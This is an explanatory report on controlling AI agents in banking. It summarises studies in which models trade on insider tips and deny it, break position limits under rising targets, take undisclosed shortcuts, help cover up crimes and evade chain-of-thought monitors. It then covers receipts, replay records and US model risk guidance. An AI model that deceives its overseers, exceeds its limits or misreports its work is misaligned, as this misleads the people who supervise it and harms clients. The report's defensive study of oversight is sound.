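Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They told GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to act as "Alpha", an agent managing shares for an invented firm called WhiteStone. The researchers supplied the market data, emails and trade results as text, so no real money moved. The model could query an analysis tool, message a colleague or trade, and after a trade it had to tell its manager, Amy, what it had based the decision on.

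*An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users* (Hogg, 2023) describes a demonstration in which an agent received an email from a colleague. The colleague had heard that a company called Linear Group was about to announce a merger, which would raise its share price, and added that management would be unhappy if anyone discovered a trade based on the tip. Trading on such information before it is public is insider trading, a crime in Britain and the United States. Other messages pressured the agent by describing its firm's poor results. The agent at first judged the trade too risky. It bought the shares after a reminder that the firm might not survive, then told Amy that it had relied on market information and internal discussion.

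The researchers ran the scenario 300 times. According to a summary of their paper, *GPT-4 Wouldn’t Lie to Me . . . Would It?*, the model bought the shares in about 75% of runs, and in about 78% of those it did not disclose the tip. When the researchers then asked whether it had known about the merger, it denied this about 88% of the time. That makes roughly 225 trades on the tip, 175 misleading reports and 154 denials. The researchers also varied the pressure and the instructions.

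| Version of the scenario | Runs with a trade on the tip | Share of those trades in which the agent hid the tip |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 78% |
| No email about the firm's poor results | 10% | 61% |
| Instructions discouraging illegal trades | 8% | 95% |
| No email about poor results and no failed trades | 0% | – |

Discouraging illegal trades cut the share of all runs ending in a hidden trade from about 58% to about 8%. But the agent hid about 95% of the illegal trades it still made, a rough figure because it rests on few trades. A bank that writes its rules into an agent's prompt should expect fewer breaches, but should not rely on the agent to report the rest.

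Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects to reading the experiment as proof that GPT-4 meant to deceive anyone, because the researchers supplied the role, goal and pressure, and the model continued the story to fit them. Shkolnikov accepts that such behaviour can do harm whatever produces it. For a bank, the objection mainly affects how to prevent the breach. If pressure in the agent's instructions and messages leads to it, the bank can remove some of that pressure, because the bank sets the agent's targets.

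### What later models did

GPT-4 is now an old model, so its rates are out of date. Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues at the Bank of Italy reproduced the misconduct only after failed attempts, and they noted in *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024) that OpenAI's o1-preview seemed more resistant.

Later results differ sharply between model families. Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025), in *Low Temperature Evaluations*, ran the scenario on six models for the Aithos Foundation, a research group. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words. Claude and GPT models had violation rates at or near zero at every temperature tested. DeepSeek's rate rose from about 3% at a temperature of zero to about 50% at 0.5, and Qwen's rose from about 3% to about 25%.

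Small wording changes also affected the results. For *Minor wording changes produce major shifts in AI behavior* (2025), Aithos wrote 36 versions of the scenario with the same dilemma and ran each 300 times on seven models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused in every version. Llama 3.3 traded in 43% of runs when the firm was called Meridian Partners and 88% when it was called Phoenix Asset Management. Even a small edit to an agent's prompt can therefore make its validation outdated.

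The scenario has also become a poor test because it is widely known. In *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, Aithos reports that Llama 3.3 broke the rule in more than 85% of runs on the published text and in about 1% on shorter versions. The model may have learned the misconduct from copies of the original paper in its training data, though Aithos leaves the cause open. Whatever the cause, a bank gets better evidence from scenarios it writes itself and keeps private.

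A model that refuses an insider trade may still break other rules. Raconteur's *AI agents consistently violate EU law* reports that when Aithos tested compliance with EU law more widely, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, complied in only 54% of cases.

In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) gave eight models simulated economic jobs. One job, managing a portfolio under a position limit (for example, 20%), provides the evidence closest to a bank's own limits. When a user explicitly asked for a trade that broke the limit, no model made it. When the models had only a return target to meet, two of them broke the limit in more than 90% of the trades they made.

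Ling and colleagues then ran each agent for 30 periods and raised the target every ten periods. All eight models kept to the limit for the first ten. Once no permitted trade could reach the target, an average of 87.5% of trades broke the limit. In matched runs with a fixed target, none did. GPT-5.4 had broken a rule in 0.3% of the one-off portfolio cases, but it broke the limit in every trade of the last 20 periods.

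A hard limit would have stopped these trades. The result also gives a risk committee reason to review an agent's performance target when it approves the agent's limits, and again whenever the business raises the target, because the model may then fail tests it passed under the lower target.

### What an agent's explanation proves

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. An agent can also explain its actions afterwards, in a report or in answer to a question. In the 2023 simulation, the reasoning and the later account sometimes contradicted each other. GPT-4's reasoning in some runs included a plan to mention only public market data to Amy, so a reviewer who read it could have caught trades that the report concealed.

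Accounts given afterwards are the weaker of the two, and Shkolnikov uses a guessing game to explain why. Someone asks a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". When asked for the number some turns later, the model answers 7. If the game is repeated with no randomness until the last answer, the model reaches the same state each time but may then name different numbers, so it cannot have settled on 7 at the start. Likewise, an agent asked on Friday why it made Tuesday's payment composes an answer from the text it has at that point. The answer may be correct, or it may be a plausible reason that played no part in the payment.

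Researchers test a model's chain of thought by planting hints. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is not the model's first answer. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In 2025, Anthropic ran such tests on models trained to reason at length and found that the models often used a hint without mentioning it.

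*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the usual conclusion, arguing that reasoning can be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer, even when it leaves the hint out. Searching for the hint's words can also mislead in the other direction, since a model may mention a hint that had no effect. This is a reasonable point about faithfulness, though the experiments behind it used fairly small models. But a reviewer at a bank still needs to know about the influence that went unmentioned. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work that treats faithfulness and ease of monitoring as separate questions, since a model's reasoning can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits a key factor.

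On 3 September 2026 OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*Safety overview*, 2026). The model's technical system card defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about misbehaviour, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI found that Astra includes less of that information and has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. When testers pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes did so during sabotage tasks.

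OpenAI says that its findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol. A bank could therefore upgrade to an agent that behaves better but is harder to check. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) quotes experts who fear that other companies will extend Astra's design until nobody can read a model's reasoning.

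Asking a model how it would behave is no substitute for testing it. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the dishonest shortcut when asked about 200 dilemmas, but it took a shortcut in 103 of 120 coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 took none in 240 attempts, and in 238 of them they reported the contradiction that made the task impossible. When GPT-5.6 Sol and two other models took shortcuts, they clearly explained the conflict to the user only 27% of the time. Coding differs from banking, but these models are recent, and they differ too much for a bank to assume that its own agent will disclose a shortcut.

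A clean report from an agent is weak evidence that a trade was proper. Suppose that one trade in 100 relies on improper information, that the agent hides this 78% of the time, as GPT-4 did, and that it never reports a proper trade as improper. Of 10,000 trades, 100 are improper, and 78 of those come with a clean report, as do all 9,900 proper trades. A clean report therefore lowers the chance that a trade is improper only from 1% to about 0.8%.

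An admission is more useful, because it gives the control functions something specific to investigate. An agent's explanation can also reveal that it misread an instruction. A committee can reasonably use explanations for both purposes, but evidence that a limit held or that a trade had a proper basis has to come from records that are made outside the agent and that the agent cannot alter. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports that when researchers told 16 models to protect a company's profits, 12 followed instructions to help cover up crimes in at least half of the runs.

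### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the second experiment, in which a Claude agent nicknamed Claudius ran a real, small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent researched products, set prices, dealt with customers and kept notes on its cash. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, restocked the shelves and also acted as the wholesaler, though the agent was not told about this second role.

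Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into giving discounts and free items, and it sold them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic and Andon Labs then changed the set-up, and Anthropic published the results in December 2025 as *Project Vend: Phase two*.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 |
| Locations | San Francisco | San Francisco, New York and London |
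| Supervisor | None | A second agent, "Seymour Cash" |
| Stock records | Basic | Always show what each item cost |
| New product requests | Quoted a price and delivery time at once | Checked both with research tools first |
| Result | Lost money over time | Few weeks with a negative profit margin |

Anthropic says one of its most effective changes was requiring Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before answering new requests. Claudius had been quoting low prices and optimistic delivery times. After the change, prices rose and waits lengthened, but the quotes became realistic. Anthropic also credits better tools, which let Claudius see the cost of its stock and send payment links to collect money before ordering. Seeing the cost made it less likely to sell at a loss. A third agent, which designed and sold branded clothing, did well partly because its job was clearly separate from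 Claudius's.

The supervising agent, Seymour Cash, helped much less. It set sales targets and announced that all financial decisions needed its approval and that every sale needed a margin of at least 50%. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, which implies more than 800 approvals. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and unlike a discount, each gave up all the revenue from a sale. Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money despite Cash's supervision.

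A person had to make every purchase from a supplier, because Claudius never had access to a payment system. That check didn't cover discounts, refunds and credits, which also cost the shop money. A cap on a bank agent's spending should likewise count waived fees, refunds and goodwill payments.

Project Vend cannot show how much each change contributed, because Anthropic changed the model, tools, instructions and management over the same period and ran no comparison shop. Employees had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts, which would have helped profits without any other change. The stakes were small too, and in one message Cash celebrated $408.75 of revenue in a day. The insider-trading simulation had a cleaner design but used imaginary money and tested a single decision. Neither organisation was a financial institution, which has clients' funds to protect and faces criminals looking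 for weaknesses. A bank therefore cannot apply either experiment's error rate to its own agents, but it can test them for the same failures.

### Using one agent to supervise another

Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic says that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots. An employee once proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for delivery in January. Cash approved it but had no knowledge that Claudius lacked, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

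Using more agents can make misconduct more likely. Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, repeated the insider-trading scenario with seven openly available models, mostly older ones. Agents working alone traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs. The researchers then divided the work among three agents, one to gather information, one to recommend a strategy and one to decide and report to the manager. These teams traded on the tip in 68.2% of runs, and in 95.6% when the firm's survival was at stake. The results undermine the idea that a decision is safer merely because several agents have looked at it, but the experiment did not test a supervisor, since none of the three agents had the job of checking compliance.

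The value of a supervising agent depends on whether it catches the first agent's errors. In a hypothetical case, an agent submits 10,000 requests, of which 200 are bad. A supervisor that misses 10% of the bad requests lets through 20. A supervisor that runs on the same model as the agent and falls for the same tricks might miss 80% and let through 160. The log would show 10,000 completed reviews in both cases, so the number of reviews is not evidence of control. Using a different model for the supervisor may reduce the overlap in errors, though two models trained on similar text could still share a mistake.

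Employees also challenged the supervisor's position. One of them claimed, with no evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the new chief executive, and Claudius eventually announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected to run the business. Anthropic's staff had to restore Cash. In a bank, an agent that can be talked into accepting a new manager would also accept that manager's approvals. The payment system, rather than the agent, should therefore check who has approved a request.

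A firm can test a supervising agent directly by mixing bad requests into its normal work. If the agent refuses all of 60 such requests, the firm can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 5% of requests like them. The test should include invoices that have already fooled the first agent, because a supervisor with the same weakness would approve them too. It also needs legitimate requests, because a supervisor that refused everything would catch every bad one.

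## Three studies of the records a reviewer needs

An agent's own account of a payment is weak evidence, so a reviewer depends on the decision record that the firm's other systems create. The information this record must contain depends on how the reviewer will use it. Suppose an agent refuses a small company's loan application, and the owner complains six months later.

An auditor might first check that the agent had the authority to refuse a loan of that size. This requires a record of only the amount, the limit in force, any approval and the time. The owner will want to know why the bank refused, and that depends on the data and rules behind the decision. The auditor might also want to replay the decision by running the same system on the same inputs to see whether it refuses again. Replay requires all of these records and a working copy of the system.

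Three papers published between August and October 2026 propose records for these purposes. Their proposals go well beyond what their authors have tested.

### Why information is not permission

*Context Is Not Authority* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which is everything it has read, from its authority to take a particular action at a given moment. The paper describes failures in which an agent had accurate information but no permission to act on it. In one, a customer service agent at a digital-asset platform quoted a customer's fees from a general fee schedule. The schedule was genuine, but the customer's account was on a different tier, and the agent had no current record of the tier.

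The distinction matters more when an agent can spend money. Suppose an agent reads an email stating that the finance director has approved a £30,000 payment. The email may be forged. Even if it is genuine, the director may have approved payment to a different bank account, or later withdrawn the approval. If the agent treats the email as permission, anyone who can get the agent to read their text can spend the firm's money, so the payment system itself has to check the approval.

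SAGE-Fin, the researchers' design, puts software between the agent and the systems that carry out its actions. One of their examples is a small purchase of Microsoft shares, which would go through these steps:

1. The agent proposes the trade. Conventional software with fixed rules turns the proposal into a structured request that names the share, the account and the size, and rejects anything it cannot interpret.
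2. The system looks up the evidence that a live trade requires, such as a fresh price, risk controls, trading-cost assumptions, tests of the strategy on past data and the user's authorisation. If anything is missing or out of date, the system can reduce the agent's authority or block the trade.
3. A controller works out the largest position allowed at that moment. It considers the market, the account's losses and the risk budget already reserved for other trades, and no favourable factor can raise a cap that another factor has lowered.
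4. The system reserves part of the risk budget and issues a receipt for the reservation. This receipt does not permit the trade.
5. After a final check, the system issues a separate execution receipt. It covers one exact order for one account, with a maximum size, an expiry time and conditions that must still hold when the order goes out.
6. The program that sends orders checks the execution receipt against current conditions just before sending. If the price is stale or the account has lost too much since step 5, it blocks the order.
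7. Afterwards, the system reconciles the result with the receipt. If the price or quantity fell outside the permitted range, the agent has less authority for similar trades until someone clears the incident.

In the prototype, the Microsoft trade went through under normal conditions, with a maximum position of 0.50%. When the researchers cut the cap for a single share to 0.10%, the system rejected the trade as too large. In a simulated market crisis, the maximum fell to zero.

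A proposed purchase of Apple shares shows why the design separates the two receipts. The system reserved a risk budget for the purchase, so a program that accepted any receipt would have sent the order. Final authorisation failed because the evidence was stale, the proposal promised a profit, and the risk controls and a required strategy test were missing.

The researchers tested the prototype on 616 cases, and it made the expected decision in every one. They had written the cases, the rules and the expected decisions themselves, so the result shows that the software follows its specification, but not how many bad trades it would stop in a real firm.

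A comparison with a simpler version on the same cases is more informative about the design. The simpler version checked receipts only when issuing them, and it approved 61 cases that the full rules reject. In eight test cases, conditions worsened after a valid receipt was issued. The simpler version let all eight through, while the full version blocked them.

Only the part of SAGE-Fin that checks replies to customers has run in live use, at an unnamed digital-asset platform. A team separate from the developers reviewed it and was strongly positive, but the researchers published no error rates. The trading controls are still a prototype and do not keep a list of used receipts, so the same receipt could authorise the same order twice. In a payment system, that would mean paying an invoice twice, so a bank would have to make each receipt work only once. SAGE-Fin also cannot control actions that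 bypass it, such as a purchase on a company card that the firm has not connected to it.

The receipts would give an auditor good evidence that a limit held, because each one ties an exact order to the limits and conditions in force. They would not explain why the agent tried to buy Microsoft shares.

### What a bank must keep to replay a decision

*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) examines the evidence needed to explain or replay a decision. Han uses the term "Verifiability Gap" for the difference between the evidence a decision requires and the evidence the institution has kept. The more authority an agent has, the more evidence its decisions require. An agent that summarises a loan file leaves the decision to a person, but if the agent refuses the loan, the institution needs records that can support the refusal.

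Han proposes that institutions keep "executable evidence bundles", from which they could run a past decision again. For the refused loan, the bundle would contain:

- The model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour, packaged with the software needed to run them.
- The tool payloads, meaning the exact data sent to and returned by each tool. A credit report requested today may differ from the one the agent read six months ago.
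- The settings, including the temperature and the random seed, a starting number that fixes the model's random choices.
- The handoffs, meaning whatever each agent passed to the next. If the first agent's summary leaves out the company's second source of income, the agent that decides never sees it, and only the handoff shows where it disappeared.
- The thresholds in force, such as the risk score at which the bank refuses a loan.

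Han also derives a minimum for how much the bank must keep. In simplified notation, it is

H(B) ≥ H(T | Y)

where B is the stored record, T is the process that led to the decision and Y is the decision itself. H measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose that eight equally likely sets of intermediate findings could each have led to a refusal. Knowing only that the agent refused, an auditor needs at least three more bits to identify which set it was, because 2³ = 8. A longer chain of agents that each summarise the last one's work loses more detail, so the bank has to store more. Meeting the minimum is no guarantee, since a bank could store gigabytes that have nothing to do with the missing findings.

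Han's clearest test of replay used an ordinary statistical credit model instead of a language model. The data were real applications for home equity credit, released by the credit-scoring company FICO. Han fitted one version of the model to 5,808 records and a refreshed version to 7,745, then compared their decisions on 1,937 others. The two versions were almost equally good at separating good borrowers from bad ones, scoring 0.7901 and 0.7899 on a standard measure, but they made different decisions on 23 applications.

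One of these was case 2270. Han's rules refused applications with a risk score of 0.55 or more and referred those between 0.45 and 0.55 to a person. The old version scored the case at 0.5580 and refused it, while the new version scored it at 0.5488 and referred it. Each version gave the same answer every time it ran. A bank that had kept only the new version could explain the referral clearly and accurately, but the applicant had been refused.

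With the old version, Han could also test the stated reasons for the refusal. Han changed one factor at a time in three tests. Each change lowered the score below 0.55 and turned the refusal into a referral, consistent with the stated reasons. Replay therefore lets a reviewer check an explanation instead of having to trust it. Han tested only a simple model with five inputs and did not measure how well anyone could explain a language model's decisions.

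### When another company runs the model

Many firms use models hosted on the provider's servers, so they have no weights to put in the bundle. The provider may also not let the firm control some settings. Han found that Claude Opus 5 returns an error when a request sets the temperature to zero to reduce randomness. Anthropic had never let users set the random seed.

Han wrote 32 cases covering credit, trading, money laundering alerts and portfolio changes, and ran them repeatedly to see how often a model gave the same answer. A small open model on a local computer, with its temperature set to zero, gave its usual answer in all 320 runs. Claude Haiku 4.5, a hosted model with a fixed version and the same temperature, did so in 319 of 320. Claude Opus 5, on its default settings, did so in 959 of 960. In the other run, it referred a clear credit approval to a person and gave a plausible reason,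 a single late payment. Han says the two exceptions prove that exact replay is not guaranteed, but warns against reading them as error rates.

New model versions are a bigger problem. Han ran the cases on four releases of Claude Opus spanning 185 days. The first two releases agreed on every case, but agreement with the first release then fell to 29 of the 32. The cases that changed in the third release were different from those that changed in the fourth, so a bank could not have used one update to predict which past decisions the next would affect. Every change was towards caution, such as holding a share instead of buying it. The newer answers may well be better, but they are not evidence of what the bank's agent did under the older release.

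A high replay score can also mislead. Han ran the small open model on 32 of the real credit applications at temperature zero, and it reproduced its answers and reasoning perfectly. It had approved all 32, including 12 that the old credit model had refused. Most banks would use a more capable model, but a committee that looked only at the replay score would have missed the problem. The committee also needs to see how the decisions vary from case to case.

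If a provider will not release the model or its settings, Han recommends giving the agent less authority or running a model locally. Running locally limits a bank to models whose weights it can obtain, and replay can still fail. When Han arranged ten copies of the small open model in a chain, with the temperature still at zero, the chain gave its usual answer on the real applications in 98.1% of runs.

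Banks have never been able to replay a loan officer's decisions. They have relied on the officer's limit, the loan file and the officer's answers to questions. An agent's later answers are less reliable than an honest officer's, so its file has to contain more, but that does not mean every action needs full replay. For most invoice payments, a reviewer only needs to confirm that the payment was within the limit, the supplier was on the approved list and the invoice matched an order. The software that checks limits is deterministic, so the bank can rerun it exactly on the recorded request, no matter who hosts the model.

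| What a reviewer may want to do | Model on the bank's own servers | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the action was within its limits | Yes | Yes |
| Rerun the limit checks on the recorded request | Yes | Yes |
| Read the data, handoffs and thresholds behind the action | Yes | Yes |
| Change one input and see whether the action changes | Yes, on the original version | Only while the provider offers that version |
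| Replay the action exactly | Usually, with fixed settings | No guarantee |

Han's stricter remedy is easier to justify when the agent refuses loans, because the applicant may demand reasons and the bank may have to show that those reasons actually drove the decision. A bank with a hosted model could let the agent approve clear cases and prepare the rest for a person, who would make any refusal and be accountable for it.

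### Authority that lapses when the system changes

Firms usually review models on a schedule. Han argues that for agents the review should follow changes to the system, because time alone does not prevent replay. A simplified version of Han's formula adds up the changes since a decision:

M = Σ mⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

Here mⱼ is how much change j matters to the decision, and pⱼ is 1 if the bank kept the earlier version and 0 if it did not. The ability to replay a decision falls as M rises. M stays at zero over two years without changes, but a single model update can immediately make replay impossible if the bank did not save the earlier version. The formula is a proposition rather than a measurement, but the results for case 2270 and the Claude releases are consistent with it.

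Han would require reauthorisation whenever the underlying model is updated, the arrangement of agents changes or a provider alters the available settings. In one test, Han compared a single agent with a group of ten, using the same small model, settings and cases, and the two arrangements agreed on only 16 of the 32 decisions. The roles Han gave the extra agents partly explain the direction of the differences, but a bank that reorganised its agents this way could change its lending decisions without anyone revising the lending policy.

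Because a full committee meeting after every update would be impractical, a bank could rerun a set of saved cases and send only the significant differences to the committee. The set has to be large enough to reveal rare changes. Han's refreshed credit model changed about 1.2% of decisions, and at that rate a random set of 32 cases would include no changed decisions about 68% of the time. With 300 cases, that falls to about 3%. All 23 of Han's changed decisions had scores within 0.0161 of a threshold, so a bank would find such changes sooner by testing borderline cases.

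Saved cases also offer some protection if a provider changes a model without telling its customers. Han found no evidence that a provider had secretly replaced a fixed version, and the changes in the Claude test came from openly dated releases.

### One summary for each deployed agent

A risk committee cannot read thousands of decision records, so *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a short standard summary for each agent in use. The paper is a working draft from MLCommons, a non-profit that develops tests for AI systems. Its lead author, Mike Hsu, formerly led the OCC as Acting Comptroller of the Currency.

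Each profile describes one deployment, which is a particular version of a model with its tools, credentials, operating environment and accountable owner. The same commercial product would need two profiles if one copy had read-only access to a test system and another had credentials for live accounts. A profile's claim that the agent works reliably applies to a stated level of autonomy, setting, set of actions and set of controls. The paper's example is an agent that handles payment exceptions, which are payments that have failed or need correcting. A committee could use that agent's profile to ask the questions in the last column.

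| Part of the profile | Entry for this agent | What a risk committee could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Carries out several steps, but a person approves each material action | How long do approvers take, and how often do they refuse? |
| Setting | Payment exceptions | Does the agent stop when a case falls outside this work? |
| Permitted actions | Read, analyse, draft and write internal notes | Do its credentials allow anything else? |
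| Prohibited actions | Move funds or communicate outside the bank | What happened when testers tried to make it do so? |
| Evidence | The bank's own tests | Should someone independent repeat them? |
| Changes that end the claim | A new model version, among others | Who would notice, and how soon? |

The profile also states whether the bank measured each entry, checked it against the system's configuration, copied it from a policy document or relied on the owner's word. If the policy allows the agent only to read records but its credentials let it change them, the profile shows the conflict. A committee could then see the difference between the agent's authority and its access, which an ordinary policy document does not show.

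Hsu and colleagues define three levels of assurance. At Level 1, the bank compiles the profile from documents and settings without running the agent. Level 2 requires the bank to test the agent in its own environment, and Level 3 requires a qualified outsider to run the tests. The profile's overall level is the lowest level reached by any of its four main parts. If outsiders have tested the agent's setting, actions and controls but the only evidence about human approval is a policy document, the whole profile is at Level 1. Some failures also block a profile no matter how good the average result is. For an agent that writes reports on suspected financial crime, a single invented fact would block the profile.

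The profile is most useful to a committee for challenging claims about human approval. The scheme requires evidence from the approval log that approvers take time, edit some proposals and refuse others. The bank can also insert harmless but incorrect proposals, block them before they take effect and count how many the approvers catch. If approvers accept almost everything automatically, the profile must classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest. Citigroup's trader, who dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click, would have done badly on any of these measures.

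Comparing agents' performance between institutions is harder. If one bank's agent passes 98% of its tests and another bank's passes 94%, but each bank wrote its own tests, the second agent may have faced harder ones. The researchers therefore allow such comparisons only when an independent assessor has run the agents in a shared environment on hidden test cases. They have not built that environment yet.

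A committee can already compare what each agent within one bank may do with how well that agent has been tested. If an agent that moves funds has only a Level 1 profile while one that drafts internal notes has reached Level 3, the bank has put its testing effort in the wrong place.

The researchers report no trials of profiles at real institutions. They would first test whether two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words, and would abandon the plan if profiles proved too costly or did not help anyone make decisions. They acknowledge that firms have an incentive to classify their agents favourably. Other controls, such as SAGE-Fin's receipts or the checks in Singapore's SAFR framework, would still have to enforce the boundaries that profiles describe. A profile cannot show what happened to a particular payment, so the bank also needs the individual decision records.

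### Cost, privacy and how long to keep records

Han expects that keeping enough evidence for replay will make a firm slower and less flexible and require more storage, but did not measure these effects. Storage is probably the smallest problem. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and each record occupies 200 kilobytes, a year of records comes to about 730 gigabytes, which would fit on one ordinary disk. The larger of the two open models Han ran locally has 8 billion weights and takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and the firm needs only one copy of each version. The firm is likely to spend more on keeping old software working and on staff who can run it than on storage.

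Profiles also take work, though Hsu and colleagues expect the first two levels to take little. For banks whose employees build many agents on one internal platform, they suggest a single profile for the platform, stating what no agent on it can do. Each agent's own profile could then come largely from the platform's records. But if one agent broke the platform's limits, every profile that relied on them would be invalid.

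Replaying a decision requires the customer's actual data, which makes privacy harder to protect. A complete record of a loan decision might contain the applicant's income, debts and correspondence, and copying it into an evidence bundle gives it another place to leak from. The thresholds are sensitive too, since a fraudster who knew them could stay just below them. Tang and colleagues faced these constraints in their own study. The platform let them describe only three failures, with names, dates, thresholds and exact wording removed, so nobody outside the platform can calculate how common such failures were.

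Some uses of the record need much less personal data. To confirm that a limit held, a reviewer can work from an account reference, the amount, the limit and the approval. A bank can also store a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Altering the file changes the code, so an auditor can use it to confirm that a loan application is the one the agent read, without a second copy in the log. Hsu and colleagues suggest that an outside assessor who needs the full data could work at the bank, so that the data never leaves.

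None of the three papers sets a retention period. A single period would work poorly because the parts of a record differ in size, sensitivity and use. Evidence that the agent stayed within its limits is compact and contains little personal data, so a bank could keep it longest, in a place where the agent cannot alter it. The bank should keep the applicant's data and the records of handoffs between agents for as long as someone may challenge the decision.

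A bank has to keep a model until customers can no longer complain about the last decision made with it. If customers had five years to complain and a bank used one version from March to September 2026, it would need a working copy until September 2031. With a hosted model, the provider decides whether to keep that version. Deleting the customer's data also makes replay permanently impossible, because the data can't be recreated from a hash, which can only authenticate a surviving copy. The bank should finish any replay needed for an open complaint before the deletion date.

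## The US model risk guidance of 2026 and the agents it leaves out

A decision record helps a reviewer examine one decision after an agent has made it. Banks also judge beforehand whether a model is good enough to make or inform such decisions, a practice they call model risk management. It covers models that range from credit scores to estimates of how much a trading desk could lose in a day. US bank supervisors rewrote their guidance on this practice in April 2026 and left AI agents out.

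### What model risk management gives a committee

Suppose a bank uses a statistical model to estimate the chance that an applicant for a personal loan will default within a year. The model uses income, debts and repayment history, and the bank lends to applicants whose estimated chance of default is below a threshold. The risk committee will never examine the model's equations, so it depends on other people's checks.

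The checks start with an inventory of the models that the bank uses or is developing. An entry for the credit model might give its owner, purpose, data and known weaknesses. The inventory also shows connections, such as when the credit card and car loan departments both rely on this model and one flaw would affect both.

The bank then ranks its models by materiality. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), materiality depends on a model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much business relies on its output. A model that decides on $2 billion of loans needs thorough testing, while one that forecasts branch queues may need only occasional monitoring.

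Validation has three parts. In the first, validators check whether the model's concept is sound. They might find that the developers used data only on applicants the bank had accepted, so the data doesn't show how the refused applicants would have repaid.

The second part, outcomes analysis, compares the model's predictions with what happened. If the model gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, it predicted 200 defaults. Were the defaults independent of one another, chance alone would make the total vary with a standard deviation of

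√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

A result between about 172 and 228 would therefore be unsurprising, but 320 defaults would mean that the model was wrong or conditions had changed, perhaps because of a recession. In ongoing monitoring, the third part, the bank repeats such comparisons as its customers, products and markets change.

All of this needs what supervisors call effective challenge, which is criticism from objective experts with enough standing to get the model changed. A validator who finds the 320 defaults but needs the head of lending's approval for a promotion may not insist on the finding. When challenge is effective, the committee can act on the findings, for instance by barring the model from approving loans above $20,000 until validators have tested it on larger ones.

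### What the agencies changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued the new guidance together on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve calls it SR 26-2 and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13. It replaced guidance from 2011, known as SR 11-7, and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, which leaves the bank in the example with only general principles.

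The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The threshold had been $1 billion, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick. Orrick also notes that the agencies dropped detailed material on testing methods and now put less weight on validators' independence. The 2011 guidance discussed separate reporting lines and validators' pay, but under the new text the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on the bank's organisational structure. This gives banks more flexibility, but committee members who cannot judge the mathematics have few better ways than checking reporting lines to tell whether a validator was free to object.

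The guidance has little legal force of its own. The agencies state that it contains no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is slightly more cautious, stating that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. As a footnote explains, examiners may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

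In another footnote, the agencies exclude generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI from the guidance because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". They add that a bank's existing risk management and governance should guide its controls for anything the guidance leaves out.

An agent might have fallen outside the guidance anyway. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates, but an agent that pays an invoice is taking an action, not producing an estimate. They also exclude software that follows fixed rules, which would include a program that blocks payments above a limit. If a lending agent consults a credit-scoring model and a separate program caps the loan, the guidance applies only to the scoring model.

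### The request for information

In the April bulletin, the OCC announced that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and, in particular, banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Agencies use such requests to gather views from banks and the public before deciding whether to write anything binding.

On 12 June, *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, still described the request as planned. There was no public sign of the request by the end of November 2026, so its questions remain unknown. It is easy to confuse with a separate FDIC request about examinations of banks' information technology, which FedScoop describes in *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. In that request, the FDIC mentions agentic AI and asks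 how examiners can tell careless adoption from controlled experiments, but does not ask how to validate an agent.

### Why validation fits agents poorly

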